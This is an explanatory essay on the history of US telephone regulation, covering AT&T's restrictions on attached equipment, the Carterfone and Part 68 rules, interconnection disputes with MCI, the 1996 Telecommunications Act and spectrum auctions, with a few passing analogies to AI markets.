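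Too strong a signal could spoil other people's calls, because long-distance calls shared amplifiers and an overloaded amplifier added noise to every call it carried. AT&T therefore limited signals at the local exchange to an average of about 0.06 milliwatts over any three seconds. A device that sent 100 times as much would use as much of an amplifier's capacity as 100 callers at the limit. People gained nothing by talking too loudly, but the owner of a computer could reduce errors in its data by turning up the power, even though this could add noise to everyone else's calls.

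Stray tones could disrupt switching and billing. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Communications Background*, most long-distance lines carried the network's own control signals on the same channel as the conversation. A tone near 2,600 hertz could register as a caller hanging up, which might end the call or produce a wrong bill. AT&T's tariff therefore limited how much of a signal's power could fall near that frequency.

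A faulty device could also let callers overhear each other. The two wires in a pair have to be electrically balanced, or they interfere with neighbouring pairs. Grounding one wire increased this interference by 20 decibels, a hundredfold increase in power. The device's owner might not notice the fault, so it could last a long time before anyone traced it.

### Hush-A-Phone and Carterfone

None of these dangers applied to the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that snapped onto a telephone so that people nearby could not overhear the speaker. Its maker had sold it since 1921, and more than 125,000 had gone into use. AT&T told shops and customers that its tariff banned the cup, and some distributors stopped selling it. The maker complained to the FCC in December 1948 and waited seven years for a decision. The FCC found that the cup did no physical harm to the telephone system but dismissed the complaint because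 the person at the other end heard a quieter and somewhat distorted voice.

The D.C. Circuit's *Hush-A-Phone Corporation v. United States of America* (1956) overturned that decision. Judge David Bazelon observed that callers could muffle their voices just as much by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece, as the telephone companies suggested. Either method affected only the two people on the call. He wrote that customers had a right to use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". In a footnote, he called it inherently unfair that AT&T could sell equipment until the FCC told it to stop, while a rival had to wait for permission to start. Under that arrangement, delay at the FCC held back only the rival's sales.

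The FCC then ordered AT&T to allow any device that did not harm its workers, its network or other customers. AT&T's new tariff still banned devices that made a direct electrical connection to the line or linked the line to another communications system. The ban on links applied to the Carterfone, which Thomas Carter, a Texas inventor, began selling in 1959. A radio operator placed an ordinary telephone handset in the Carterfone's cradle, and the caller could then talk to someone on a mobile radio.

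AT&T argued that it was responsible for the whole telephone system and so needed absolute control over every part. It also warned that outside suppliers would resist improvements that made their products obsolete. The FCC had readily accepted such arguments in the 1940s and 1950s, according to the historian Peter Temin, but FCC official Bernard Strassburg now insisted that AT&T explain exactly how the Carterfone would damage the network. *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968), the FCC's decision, found no material harm and struck down the ban because it covered harmless devices as well as harmful ones. AT&T might not have known that the Carterfone was harmless, but the FCC considered this irrelevant because AT&T would have banned it either way. The FCC said that telephone companies could still exclude harmful devices and set technical standards.

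### The protective device

AT&T decided against standards and in October 1968 filed a tariff that let customers attach other firms' equipment only through a protective device, which AT&T would supply, install and maintain at the customer's expense. The FCC noted in 1969 that the telephone company also had to supply the dial and any other equipment that controlled the network, except at some military sites and in remote or hazardous places. The FCC let the tariff take effect but said it was not approving it.

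AT&T had some reasonable concerns. It feared that its competitors would sue it under antitrust law if it set and enforced standards for them. It also thought that good equipment, badly installed or maintained, could do as much harm as bad equipment.

But only customers who bought from rivals had to pay for the device. Higdon (1992), in *Exactly What Was Carterfone?*, remembered a $100 installation charge and $5.50 a month for the device that a home answering machine needed, which would total $298 over three years. One customer's memory is weak evidence of what AT&T generally charged.

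Litton, which sold business telephone systems and later sued AT&T, claimed that the device alone cost more than renting a telephone from AT&T. It also said the charge had shut rivals out of office systems with five lines or fewer, which made up over 90% of one of its two main markets. The telephone companies said the charges only covered their costs. Even if that was true, the rule raised rivals' costs, as in Salop and Scheffman's theory, because AT&T's own customers did not need the device. Without the rule, rivals might still have faced some of the extra cost, since they would have had to build protection into their own products.

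Rivals also depended on AT&T to deliver the device. Litton complained that AT&T ignored letters about installation dates, changed the dates and failed to provide the equipment. A jury later found that AT&T's delays in providing devices were anticompetitive.

The clearest sign of favouritism came from two Atlanta hotels that used the same brand of switchboard. One hotel rented its switchboard from AT&T, which had bought it from the manufacturer, and needed no protective device. The other bought directly from the manufacturer and had to use one. If AT&T trusted its own installers more, it could have inspected the second hotel's installation, which would have cost a rival's customers less than a permanent monthly charge for the device.

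AT&T's internal papers made the safety argument look even weaker. A task force wrote in early 1968 that the device would be "a redundant, artificial and economic barrier" to customers who wanted their own equipment. An internal report, apparently from 1971, said telephone companies found it almost impossible to cite cases of harm. The jury found that AT&T had acted in bad faith and awarded Litton about $92 million, which was tripled by law. The Second Circuit upheld the verdict, though it had to view the evidence in the light most favourable to Litton. AT&T blamed Litton's failure on poor products and a bribery scandal.

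### What the 1970 panel found

The FCC had meanwhile asked the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government, to examine the technical dispute. It asked whether telephone companies needed to supply the dialling equipment or the protective device, what connection standards should contain, and how to administer them. The academy's panel had a chairman and 14 other members, including executives of AT&T and its research arm, Bell Laboratories, and people from Xerox, the computer maker Univac and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

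The National Academy of Sciences' *A Technical Analysis of the Common Carrier/User Interconnections Area* (1970) concluded that uncontrolled connection to the telephone network would be harmful, and that AT&T's limits on signals had a sound technical basis. The network had no filters or limiters to correct signals that broke those limits. However, the report also concluded that engineers could specify the hazards and the protection needed clearly enough for people with ordinary technical skills to act on.

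The panel judged two remedies adequate, alone or together: AT&T's protective device, and a properly authorised set of standards with enforced certification of equipment, installation and maintenance. The choice between them depended partly on economics and the structure of the industry, which the panel had no mandate to consider. The letter presenting the panel's main findings ranks neither remedy above the other, although AT&T later told the court that the panel had favoured the device on balance. Because AT&T had people on the panel, the panel's acceptance of certification is stronger evidence than its support for AT&T's limits.

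### Registration under Part 68

A committee that included AT&T then drew up a model certification programme for office switchboards. Some AT&T managers preferred certification too, according to Litton, but the company's chairman, John deButts, publicly rejected it in September 1973. Several state regulators also supported the protective device. Safety may not have been their only reason, because telephone companies charged more than cost for advanced equipment and used the surplus to keep home telephone service cheap.

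In 1975 the FCC adopted a registration programme, Part 68 of its rules, which set technical limits that equipment had to meet to connect safely without a protective device. Any manufacturer could have a model tested against the limits and apply to register it. Once the FCC had registered the model, customers could plug in any unit without further approval. *North Carolina Utilities Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977), the Fourth Circuit decision that upheld the programme, notes that manufacturers could still sell unregistered equipment for use with a protective device.

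Telephone companies also had to register their own equipment, which addressed the unequal treatment of the two Atlanta hotels. But the FCC exempted almost all of their equipment that was already in use. The exemption gave incumbents an advantage, but it was not clearly favouritism, because years of use had provided some evidence about the equipment's safety.

The procedures ran to 112 pages, according to the online History of Computer Communications. Complying with them was partly a fixed cost, but manufacturers had to register each model rather than each unit. The FCC also simplified the process at the suggestion of the telephone companies, which estimated that the changes saved $250 million.

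The FCC at first left out office switchboards and similar business systems, the products Litton had tried to sell. It admitted them in 1976 if they contained protective circuits, and dropped that condition in April 1978 for systems that were properly registered and installed. That was almost ten years after the Carterfone decision and four years after Litton had left the market.

The FCC later handed most of the work to private bodies. Under the FCC's *2000 biennial regulatory review of adopting technical criteria and approving terminal equipment* (2001), a private council publishes the technical limits. A manufacturer can get approval from an independent certification body or give customers its own declaration that the product complies. The FCC's *Technical criteria for terminal equipment* (2018) presumes that the council's limits are valid but allows appeals. Appeals matter because a council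 controlled by incumbents could write limits to suit their own products.

Private certifiers bring risks of their own. In 2025 the FCC barred certifiers and test laboratories from its equipment authorisation programme if they were controlled by organisations that the government considers security threats.

### Entry and harm

Rivals were selling equipment before registration began. Litton entered the market in 1971 and said that within 18 months it accounted for almost a quarter of all sales by AT&T's competitors. Some customers were evidently willing to buy from rivals despite the extra cost.

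In 1977 the telephone companies could not show that they had lost equipment sales since 1969, even though they said they charged more than cost for advanced equipment. The Fourth Circuit inferred that customers did not care much about price, and so expected registration to make little difference. But the protective device may instead have kept rivals from offering much lower prices. Sales before 1978 cannot show which explanation is right. The best test would be whether, once business customers could connect equipment directly, the number of manufacturers rose and prices and AT&T's market share fell.

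The evidence on harm is also thin. In 1975 the FCC found that customers had long used rival equipment without a protective device and that nobody had demonstrated harm to the network. AT&T conceded that it had no statistically meaningful data. But the lack of evidence does not prove that harm was rare, because interference between lines is hard to trace and a telephone company might not have known that customers were using rival equipment.

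The FCC dropped the protective circuits in 1978 and stopped approving equipment itself in 2001, which it probably would not have done if registered equipment had been causing serious trouble. This evidence is indirect, because a regulator can relax its rules for other reasons, such as saving money. A better test would compare faults and injuries per line before and after registration, especially if it separated registered equipment from equipment that the telephone companies supplied.

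### Why certification suited telephones

The hazards were few and physical, and engineers could measure each one. Two competent laboratories testing the same telephone should get nearly the same results, which gives a certifier little room to favour firms it already knows. The panel also pointed out that any dangerous voltage from a customer's device entered the network only where the device met the line. A tester could therefore concentrate on that connection, whatever the device was for.

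Outsiders could also check how AT&T had arrived at its limits, so a rival that thought a limit too strict could say which number was wrong. AT&T's long-distance amplifiers worked best when the average signal on each channel was 16 decibels below one milliwatt. Engineers could allow 3 decibels more, because some channels were idle and people usually take turns speaking. A signal lost about 1 decibel between the local exchange and the point where the standard applied, so AT&T could allow 1 decibel more at the exchange. The limit at the exchange was therefore −16 + 3 + 1 = −12 decibels relative to one milliwatt, or about 0.06 milliwatts.

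The hazards were also stable. Units of the same model were much alike, and a telephone that passed its test would behave much the same until it broke, which may not be true of an AI model. But the network did change, and some of AT&T's limits protected a new transmission system that was not yet in wide use. An incumbent that plans the network's future could use such plans to justify stricter limits on rivals, so someone else needs to review those plans.

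Testing a model of equipment could not stop someone from driving a staple through a telephone wire, so the panel also wanted checks on installation and maintenance. Registration opened the network only to equipment, so a firm that wanted to connect a competing telephone network still needed the incumbent's cooperation.

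## What made telephone companies connect competing networks?

Even after the Carterfone decision, a competing telephone network needed interconnection, a link to the incumbent's network that let customers of both call each other. Incumbents resisted this for decades. The best evidence suggests that they cooperated more readily when a regulator could withhold something they wanted until they did.

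When Congress opened local telephone service to competition in 1996, incumbents had 99.7% of the market, according to the FCC's *Advancing IP Interconnection* (2025). Suppose one incumbent had that entire share, one entrant had the other 0.3%, their networks weren't connected, and people called one another at random. The entrant's customers could complete only 3 of every 1,000 calls they tried, and the incumbent's customers 997. A link would let everyone complete every call, making the entrant's service more than 300 times as useful by this measure but the incumbent's only 0.3% better. The incumbent would therefore gain almost nothing from connecting and would risk losing its monopoly. Two networks of equal size would each double their customers' reach by connecting, so they might well do it without a regulator ordering them to.

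People mostly call people they know, so a new phone company can be useful to a business that wants to link its own offices. MCI started that way, but it still needed AT&T's local wires.

### MCI and the essential facilities doctrine

In 1963 MCI's predecessor asked the FCC for permission to build a chain of microwave radio towers between Chicago and St. Louis and rent private lines to businesses. AT&T opposed the plan, and the FCC took six years to approve it. The Seventh Circuit's ruling in MCI's later antitrust case, *MCI Communications Corp. v. AT&T Co.* (1983), explains that MCI could carry calls between the two cities but needed AT&T's wires to reach customers' offices.

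In 1971 the FCC opened specialised long-distance services to competition. It put off ruling on interconnection because AT&T had agreed to negotiate, and it did not specify which services the decision covered. AT&T thought it covered only direct lines between two fixed points. MCI also wanted to sell services that passed through AT&T's local switches, and it raised $110 million to serve the wider market it believed the FCC had opened.

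AT&T and MCI began negotiating a national agreement in September 1972 and made little progress in nine months. In August 1973 AT&T decided, without telling MCI, to file its connection terms with 49 state commissions instead of the FCC. In one AT&T official's words, the controversy would "spread to 49 jurisdictions". AT&T went on negotiating until MCI found out by accident. At the end of 1973 a federal court ordered AT&T to make the connections, but an appeals court reversed the order on 15 April 1974. The next day AT&T told its local companies to disconnect MCI's customers on 24 hours' notice, although the FCC was expected to rule at any time. The FCC ruled for MCI a week later, and AT&T provided the connections within ten days. MCI had already postponed 15 of its 34 planned routes and dismissed almost a third of its employees.

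In 1980 a jury awarded MCI $600 million, which the trial court tripled, as the law required. The Seventh Circuit upheld part of the verdict and ordered a new trial on damages. It relied on the essential facilities doctrine, under which a monopolist may have to share something its competitors cannot do without. Stanford's *The AT&T Breakup* lists the four things MCI had to show: a monopolist controlled the facility, a competitor could not practically or reasonably duplicate it, the monopolist had refused to let the competitor use it, and sharing it was feasible.

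MCI's president testified that duplicating the local telephone system would be physically impossible, and the court treated local connections as essential. But MCI had also asked to link its lines to AT&T's long-distance lines so that its customers could reach cities MCI did not serve. The court rejected that claim because MCI was in the business of building long-distance lines and had not shown that it couldn't build lines to those cities.

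The law review article *The Essential Facilities Doctrine* calls the test for an essential facility circular because it already assumes that the facility is essential. The ruling on long-distance lines suggests that a court can avoid this problem by asking whether a competitor could build its own facility, since the court does not first have to decide whether to call the facility essential. The article also quotes the legal scholar Phillip Areeda, who objected that the doctrine starts by assuming that every business asset is open to sharing. That objection is harder to answer, because a firm that expects to share whatever it builds may build less.

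AT&T said that it had refused some connections in the public interest. The court accepted that this could be a defence if a company had a reasonable basis for its view, held it in good faith and could point to "concrete, articulable concerns". The jury found that AT&T had not met this standard, and the court thought the finding was supported by AT&T's internal papers, which referred to "buying time" through "delaying tactics". AT&T had also insisted on connecting with MCI only at the customer's premises, although one of its own studies had found that this duplicated equipment, degraded service and raised costs. But the jury cleared AT&T of harassing MCI by installing lines late or badly. A gatekeeper that refuses access on safety grounds could reasonably face the same standard that the court applied to AT&T's public-interest defence.

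MCI sued in March 1974 and was still facing a new trial on damages nine years later. Its customers were reconnected because of the FCC's order, not the lawsuit. An entrant that is short of cash may not survive long enough to collect damages, so it needs someone who can order the connection quickly.

### The Telecommunications Act of 1996

A separate lawsuit by the US government led to the break-up of AT&T in 1984. AT&T kept its long-distance business, and seven regional companies, known as the Bell companies, took over its local networks. They inherited local monopolies but could not sell most long-distance service. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 ended the legal monopolies and set rules for sharing the networks.

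Under section 251 of the Act, every telecommunications carrier must connect with the others, directly or indirectly. Incumbents have further duties, although most rural companies are exempt. An incumbent must negotiate in good faith and link its network to an entrant's at any technically feasible point. The link must be at least as good as those the incumbent provides for itself, on just, reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms. The incumbent must also let entrants install equipment in its buildings. The Act gave entrants three ways into the market:

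| Way in | What the entrant provides | What the incumbent provides | Pricing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own network | Lines, switches, sales and billing | A link for exchanging calls | Based on cost |
| Leased parts | Whatever it does not lease | Parts of its network, such as the line to a home | Long-run incremental cost |
| Resale | Sales and billing | Its finished telephone service | Retail price minus the retailing costs it saves |

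Long-run incremental cost is the extra cost of supplying a part of the network over the long run, regardless of what the incumbent originally paid for it. In a hypothetical example, an incumbent charges $25 a month for telephone service and spends $5 on billing and marketing. A reseller that buys the service for $20 and also charges $25 makes money only if its own billing and marketing cost less than $5. If the line alone has a long-run incremental cost of $12, an entrant that leases it at that cost and charges $25 has $13 to cover its switches, sales and profit.

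Under Section 252, the incumbent and the entrant had 135 days from the entrant's request to negotiate freely, according to Mini (2001) in *The Role of Incentives for Opening Monopoly Markets*. Between day 135 and day 160, either company could ask the state's utility commission to arbitrate, and the commission had to settle the open issues within nine months of the original request. The companies then wrote its decisions into a contract, which counted as approved if the commission did not act within 30 days of receiving it. Inaction by the commission at that stage therefore helped the entrant, whereas inaction by the New York Fed kept TNB out of the market.

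Commissions usually issued an arbitration decision within nine months, but the decision was often incomplete. The companies also had no deadline for drafting the contract, so an incumbent that lost the arbitration could keep arguing about the wording.

An entrant could also skip negotiation by adopting the terms of an agreement that the incumbent had already made with another firm. This right saved small entrants the fixed cost of arbitration and made it harder for an incumbent to treat one rival better than another. It may also have made incumbents less generous, since a concession to one entrant became available to all. The right was of little use to an entrant that did not know the terms, and Mini found that state commissions had often let companies keep terms in their final contracts confidential.

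### A reward for opening the network

Section 271 gave the Bell companies an extra reason to cooperate. A Bell company could sell long-distance service to its local customers in a state only after the FCC approved its application. To win approval, it had to satisfy a 14-point checklist, which included sharing its network on nondiscriminatory terms.

Suppose that opening its network costs an incumbent $10 million a month in lost local profits, and that long-distance service would earn it $30 million. A Bell company that must open its network to get permission to sell long-distance service gains $20 million a month by doing so. An incumbent that may already sell long-distance service earns the $30 million either way, so opening its network costs it $10 million. Only the threat of a larger penalty would give it a financial reason to cooperate. Once a Bell company has permission, it is in the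 same position or a worse one, because rivals then also threaten its sales of local and long-distance service as a package.

The Justice Department warned that if the FCC let a Bell company into the long-distance market too early, the company would cooperate much less. Critics thought section 271 was unnecessary because section 251 already required cooperation, and that section 271 only delayed the Bell companies' entry into long-distance service, where more competition would have benefited customers.

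GTE, a local telephone company about as large as the average Bell company, provides a test of these claims. It had the same duties under section 251 as the Bell companies, but it could sell long-distance service without passing the checklist. The chief executive of Ameritech, a Bell company, pointed out this difference in 1996 and asked, "what's their incentive?"

Mini compared how GTE and the Bell companies dealt with AT&T, an entrant in local service since the break-up. His sample covered 23 of the 28 states where GTE operated. In 22 of them, AT&T also negotiated with a Bell company under the same state commission. All of these negotiations ended in arbitration.

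| Measure | Bell companies | GTE |
|---|---|---|
| States with an approved agreement by March 1999 | 20 of 22 | 13 of 23 |
| Average time to approval in the 12 states where both had agreements | 414 days | 657 days |
| Estimated time to approval, allowing for unfinished negotiations | 462 days | 853 days |
| States where the company sued before the commission's final order | 3 of 22 | 17 of 23 |
| States where it offered AT&T the smaller discount on household service for resale | 3 of 18 | 15 of 18 |
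| States where it asked the higher price, relative to cost, for leased lines | 5 of 16 | 11 of 16 |

Courts dismissed 13 of GTE's 17 early lawsuits, and GTE withdrew another. Mini found no sign that the lawsuits themselves delayed agreements, but the suits gave AT&T reason to expect a long and expensive fight.

GTE got no better terms than the Bell companies did, but its tougher demands may have improved the terms for both. When GTE offered a resale discount that was 10% smaller, commissions tended to set the Bell company's discount about 2% lower, after allowing for what AT&T and the Bell company had proposed. Mini suggests that commissions were reluctant to treat two large incumbents in the same state very differently. If so, GTE's resistance also hurt entrants in the Bell companies' areas, and a simple comparison of the two sets of prices understates the effect of the reward.

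Entry was also greater in the Bell companies' areas. Mini used data from the end of 1998 and controlled for the size and density of each market, profit margins and the amount of long-distance calling. His estimates imply that the share of household lines at exchanges where entrants had installed equipment was about 2.4 times as high for Bell companies as for other incumbents. For business lines it was about 1.6 times as high. Entrants also resold more business lines in the Bell companies' areas. There was no clear difference in resale of household lines, but entrants resold only about 1% of those.

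AT&T helped fund the study and provided data on its negotiations. It may also have tried harder to reach agreements with the Bell companies, whose areas tended to be larger and have more business customers. But in most states it approached both incumbents within days of each other, and its price demands were about equally tough on both. Even in California and Texas, where the two companies' areas were fairly similar, the Bell company reached agreement sooner, by two months and six months respectively.

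The larger problem is that GTE was only one company. Mini's statistical tests treat each state as a separate observation, but GTE may have followed one strategy everywhere, and it did at first negotiate with AT&T nationally. The evidence that GTE behaved differently is strong, but the evidence about why is weaker. Unusually combative managers could have produced the same pattern, although Mini found little sign that GTE had been more aggressive before 1996. He also could not tell whether the benefits of section 271 outweighed the harm of keeping the Bell companies out of long-distance service, or whether those companies had cooperated too much, for example by leasing lines below cost.

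### Penalties in New York

The FCC let Verizon sell long-distance service in New York in December 1999. Late that year, entrants complained that Verizon was leaving many of their orders unfilled. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004) describes an ordering system in which an entrant sent each order to Verizon electronically and Verizon was supposed to send back confirmations as it completed each step. If the system failed, the entrant could not serve the customers it had won.

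The FCC and New York's state commission investigated. Verizon agreed to pay the US Treasury $3 million, and the state commission made it liable to the entrants for another $10 million. Verizon also had to report on its performance and faced further penalties if the failures continued. By July 2000 the FCC had ended its settlement and the state commission had lifted its extra reporting requirement.

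The penalties may not have been enough to deter a large company. Suppose Verizon earned $10 a month more from a customer it kept than from one whose line it leased to a rival. The $13 million would equal a year's extra profit on about 108,000 customers, in a state with millions of telephone lines. The threat of further penalties, or of losing permission to sell long-distance service, probably mattered more.

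The complaints came at about the time Verizon received its reward, when its incentive to cooperate should have weakened. But the failures could have been accidental, and one case cannot show that cooperation generally declined after approval.

The day after Verizon settled with the FCC, a New York law firm with AT&T telephone service sued Verizon under antitrust law, alleging that the company had filled its own customers' orders first to discourage people from switching. All nine Supreme Court justices ruled for Verizon, though three did not join the main opinion. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the essential facilities doctrine served no purpose where the 1996 Act already provided access. Project DISCO's *Antitrust in 60 Seconds* quotes the Court as finding no need "either to recognize it or to repudiate it". The Court also thought that antitrust courts would struggle to judge many technical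 disputes and that their mistakes could discourage legitimate competition.

Regulators in New York dealt with the failures within months, whereas MCI's antitrust case lasted years, which supports the Court's reasoning. But that reasoning depends on the regulator acting. The FCC had authority over AT&T throughout the dispute with MCI, yet AT&T could stall, partly because the FCC had issued a vague decision in 1971 and put off the question of interconnection.

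### Entry and investment

Hundreds of new local carriers entered the market in the late 1990s, and many failed when investors lost confidence in telecommunications companies. NorthPoint, Winstar, Covad and Rhythms filed for bankruptcy in 2001, and McLeodUSA and XO in 2002. Incumbents' resistance may have contributed, but it cannot fully explain the failures, because the crash also bankrupted companies that depended much less on local networks, such as the undersea cable builder Global Crossing.

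The entrants' combined share of local lines kept growing, to nearly a fifth by 2005. But many of those lines belonged to entrants that leased everything from the incumbent, including the switch, and added little except sales and billing. In 2005 the FCC ended incumbents' duty to lease local switches for households and small businesses, and the competition that depended on that duty did not last much longer. That year two Bell companies, SBC and Verizon, agreed to buy AT&T and MCI, which had been among the largest users of such leases.

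Incumbents argued that cheap access discouraged investment. The U.S. Supreme Court also warned in *Trinko* that forced sharing could weaken both sides' incentive to build. Suppose an incumbent can spend $100 million on a network that is equally likely to earn $240 million or $60 million. Expected earnings are $150 million, so the investment is worthwhile. Now suppose rivals can lease the network cheaply if it succeeds, limiting the incumbent's earnings to $110 million, but the incumbent still bears the loss if it fails. Expected earnings fall to $85 million, and the incumbent does not build. A regulator could solve this by raising the access price enough for a successful network to earn at least $140 million.

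This argument is strongest for new networks. It applies less to copper lines that incumbents had built as protected monopolies, because lower access prices could discourage maintenance but could not undo the original investment. In 2003 the FCC took some account of this difference by largely exempting new fibre lines to homes from the leasing rules. Supporters of cheap access argued that entrants could lease first and build once they had enough customers. But some might never build if leasing stayed cheap enough.

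### Britain's separation of Openreach

Britain tried to change the incumbent's incentives by reorganising the company. BT owned the local lines its rivals needed and competed with them to sell telephone and internet service. A cloud company that competes with its own customers has the same conflict of interest. In 2005 BT promised the regulator, Ofcom, that it would put the lines in a separate division, Openreach, which launched in January 2006. For key products, Openreach had to offer rivals the same prices, timescales and ordering systems as the rest of BT, so an ordering failure like Verizon's would also have affected BT's own sales. Openreach later became a separate company with its own board, but BT still owns it, so BT's shareholders still profit if Openreach's decisions favour BT.

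*Unbundling the Incumbent* (Nardotto, Valletti and Verboven, 2015) compared local areas across the United Kingdom over several years as rivals leased BT's lines and installed their own broadband equipment. Their entry increased the number of broadband subscribers at first but no longer did so once the market had matured. It continued to improve the quality of service, because entrants offered faster connections than BT. Competition from cable companies, which had their own networks, increased both the number of subscribers and the quality of service.

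Those findings suggest that access rules can improve service even when they no longer bring in new customers, and that a rival network may do more where one exists. They are weaker evidence about the effects of separation itself, because Openreach began operating across almost the whole country at once, so there were no similar areas without it to compare. BT had also cut its charges for leasing lines shortly before, which could explain some of the entry.

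### The duty to connect today

In October 2025 the FCC proposed to end incumbents' special duty to connect directly with entrants, and their related duty to house entrants' equipment, by 31 December 2028. Every carrier would still have to connect with other carriers, directly or indirectly. The FCC argued that the special duty forces companies to maintain obsolete equipment just to exchange calls. By June 2024, 74.5% of household landlines and 80.2% of business lines used internet technology, to which the FCC has never applied the special duty.

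The FCC also pointed out that incumbents' traditional lines now make up only 3.1% of the voice market, compared with the incumbents' 99.7% share of local service in 1996. This comparison exaggerates the change because the 3.1% leaves out incumbents' internet-based subscriptions, which are now 73% of their retail total. Including them would raise the share to roughly 11%. The voice market in this figure also appears to include mobile phones. Incumbents have still lost most of the market, and a company with 11% of customers needs its rivals' networks much more than one with 99.7% did. But a national average can hide places where an entrant still has to deal with one dominant company.

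INCOMPAS (2026), which represents competing carriers, told the FCC that the special duty remained essential and that price increases after the FCC lifted earlier duties showed why regulators should stay involved. Those increases could mean that incumbents had used their market power or that the old prices had been too low to cover costs. The FCC would need to compare the new prices with costs to tell which. NTCA (2026), which represents rural carriers, supported ending the duty only after the FCC had a clear framework for connecting internet-based networks. The International Center for Law & Economics supported the FCC's plan, arguing that the rules discourage investment and that payments between carriers reward companies for keeping old technology.

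In February 2026, the FCC (2026) also proposed phasing out the remaining charges that carriers pay one another for calls, so that each would recover its costs from its own customers. In March, it made it easier for companies to retire old networks. According to TLP's *FCC Releases Adopted R&O Modernizing Networks and Services* (2026), the March order includes requirements to keep emergency calls working when a carrier shuts down the links between networks. The order (FCC, 2026) cites the interconnection proposal as a separate proceeding. The FCC does not appear to have adopted the interconnection proposal since, so incumbents' special duty to connect remains in force for traditional telephone networks.

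## Did auctions and reserved licences open the radio spectrum to new firms?

A company that wants to reach customers without an incumbent's wires can use radio, but it needs a licence from the FCC. The FCC and its predecessor chose licence holders through hearings until the 1980s, then often by lottery, and since 1994 mostly by auction. Auctions left officials much less room for favours. But new firms gained most where governments also reserved licences for them or limited what incumbents could buy, and incumbents later bought many of those firms.

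### Interference

Two transmitters using the same frequency in the same place can drown each other out. In 1926 an American court ruled that the government had no power to restrict a station's frequency or hours. Stations then changed frequency and raised their power as they liked, and in some cities listeners could hardly make out a programme. Congress created the Federal Radio Commission in February 1927, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) took over its work in 1934.

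An FCC licence specifies the frequencies, the area, the maximum power and how much signal may spill into neighbouring bands. These limits apply to every holder, and a transmitter that meets them causes no more interference when a new firm operates it than when AT&T does. The FCC could therefore control interference without deciding which firm deserved the licence. The Federal Reserve cannot so easily control the danger from a bank without judging the people behind it, because that danger depends largely on who runs the bank.

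Interference rules can still be hardest on an entrant with a new use for its spectrum. In 2012 the FCC moved to stop LightSquared from building a ground network on satellite frequencies, after tests showed that its signals would disrupt GPS receivers. The company soon filed for bankruptcy. But an incumbent with the same plan would have caused the same interference.

### Hearings

When several applicants wanted one licence, the commission compared their merits at a hearing. The law required it to grant licences according to "public interest, necessity, or convenience", a standard quoted in Essential Scholars' *Essential Ronald Coase* (2023). Commissioners considered local ownership, experience, programme plans and other media interests. Each factor was reasonable to consider, but no rule set its weight, so commissioners could justify almost any winner.

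Four applicants wanted the television licence for Channel 10 in Miami, and the FCC's hearing examiner recommended the owner of a local radio station. In February 1957 the commissioners chose a subsidiary of National Airlines instead. A year later a House subcommittee learned that one commissioner, Richard Mack, had taken money from a lawyer who had lobbied him for the airline. Mack resigned. The FCC later found that three of the four applicants had privately tried to influence commissioners, and it gave the licence to the fourth. The original winner belonged to an airline, so vague criteria had helped an applicant with influence rather than an incumbent broadcaster.

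Soon after the scandal, the economist Ronald Coase criticised the whole system of awarding licences on merit. Coase (1959), in *The Federal Communications Commission*, argued that the government could define rights to use frequencies and sell them to the highest bidder, much as people buy and sell land. An agency that chose by merit had no measure in money of what each use was worth, and it knew less than the firms that wanted the spectrum. Hazlett, Porter and Smith (2010), in *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase*, explain that Coase saw government regulation and private ownership as two ways to prevent conflicts between users. The government restricts uses, while owners trade rights at a price, and for Coase the choice depended on which did so at a lower net cost. When he presented the idea to the FCC, a commissioner asked whether it was a joke.

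Moss and Fein (2003), in *Radio Regulation Revisited*, reply that lawmakers in the 1920s also feared that a few companies would control a powerful political medium. Selling licences to the highest bidder does nothing to prevent such control and may make it more likely.

### Lotteries and the first mobile phone licences

In 1981 the FCC decided to issue two cellular licences in each local market and reserved one for the local telephone company. This was the reverse of a set-aside, which reserves a licence or block of spectrum for new or small firms. Telephone companies had the engineers and money to start quickly, and the second licence prevented a monopoly. But they had few rivals for the reserved licence and could usually settle who would get it, while other applicants fought over the second one at the FCC. In Chicago the telephone company's service opened in October 1983, more than a year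 before its competitor's.

Hearings were too slow for hundreds of markets, so the FCC turned to lotteries, which Congress had authorised in 1981. The lotteries treated applicants equally, but applying cost little and a licence could be worth millions. The FCC received nearly 400,000 applications, many from people who did not intend to run a telephone company. Incumbents could then buy licences from the winners. In 1989 one group won the licence for Cape Cod and sold it to Southwestern Bell, an established telephone company, for about $41 million.

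Congress authorised auctions in 1993, and the FCC held the first in July 1994. In *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users*, Hazlett gives four reasons why this took 67 years, including regulators' own interest in influencing broadcasting. That interest would explain why Congress at first excluded radio and television licences from the auctions.

### Paying to keep a rival out

An auction awards a licence to the firm that will pay the most. This is usually the firm that can do the most with the spectrum, but an incumbent may also bid to protect the profit it would lose to a new competitor.

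Suppose the FCC auctions one licence in a city. An entrant would earn $100 million from it over the life of the licence, and the new competition would cut existing firms' profits by $150 million in total. An incumbent would use the spectrum to save $20 million on its network. An incumbent's bid then depends on its own share of the $150 million loss.

| Incumbents in the city | Value of using the licence ($m) | Own profit protected ($m) | Incumbent's highest bid ($m) | Entrant's highest bid ($m) | Winner |
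|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 20 | 150 | 170 | 100 | Incumbent |
| A leader that would bear 60% of the loss | 20 | 90 | 110 | 100 | Incumbent |
| Three of equal size | 20 | 50 | 70 | 100 | Entrant |

A monopolist outbids an entrant even though it would get only a fifth as much use from the spectrum as the entrant would. Three equal incumbents lose to the entrant because each would prefer one of the others to pay for keeping it out. The danger that incumbents will buy spectrum to block entry is therefore greatest in concentrated markets, and an auction of scarce AI chips would carry the same danger. It shrinks when the government sells several licences at once, since an incumbent would have to buy all of them to keep entrants out.

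The Department of Justice (2013) made this argument to the FCC, using the terms "use value" and "foreclosure value". It was most concerned about frequencies below one gigahertz, where signals travel further and pass through walls more easily. AT&T and Verizon held 78% of that spectrum, while Sprint and T-Mobile, the other national operators, had almost none. The department expected new spectrum to do more good if their rivals held it, unless there was compelling evidence that AT&T and Verizon were using their licences efficiently and still lacked capacity.

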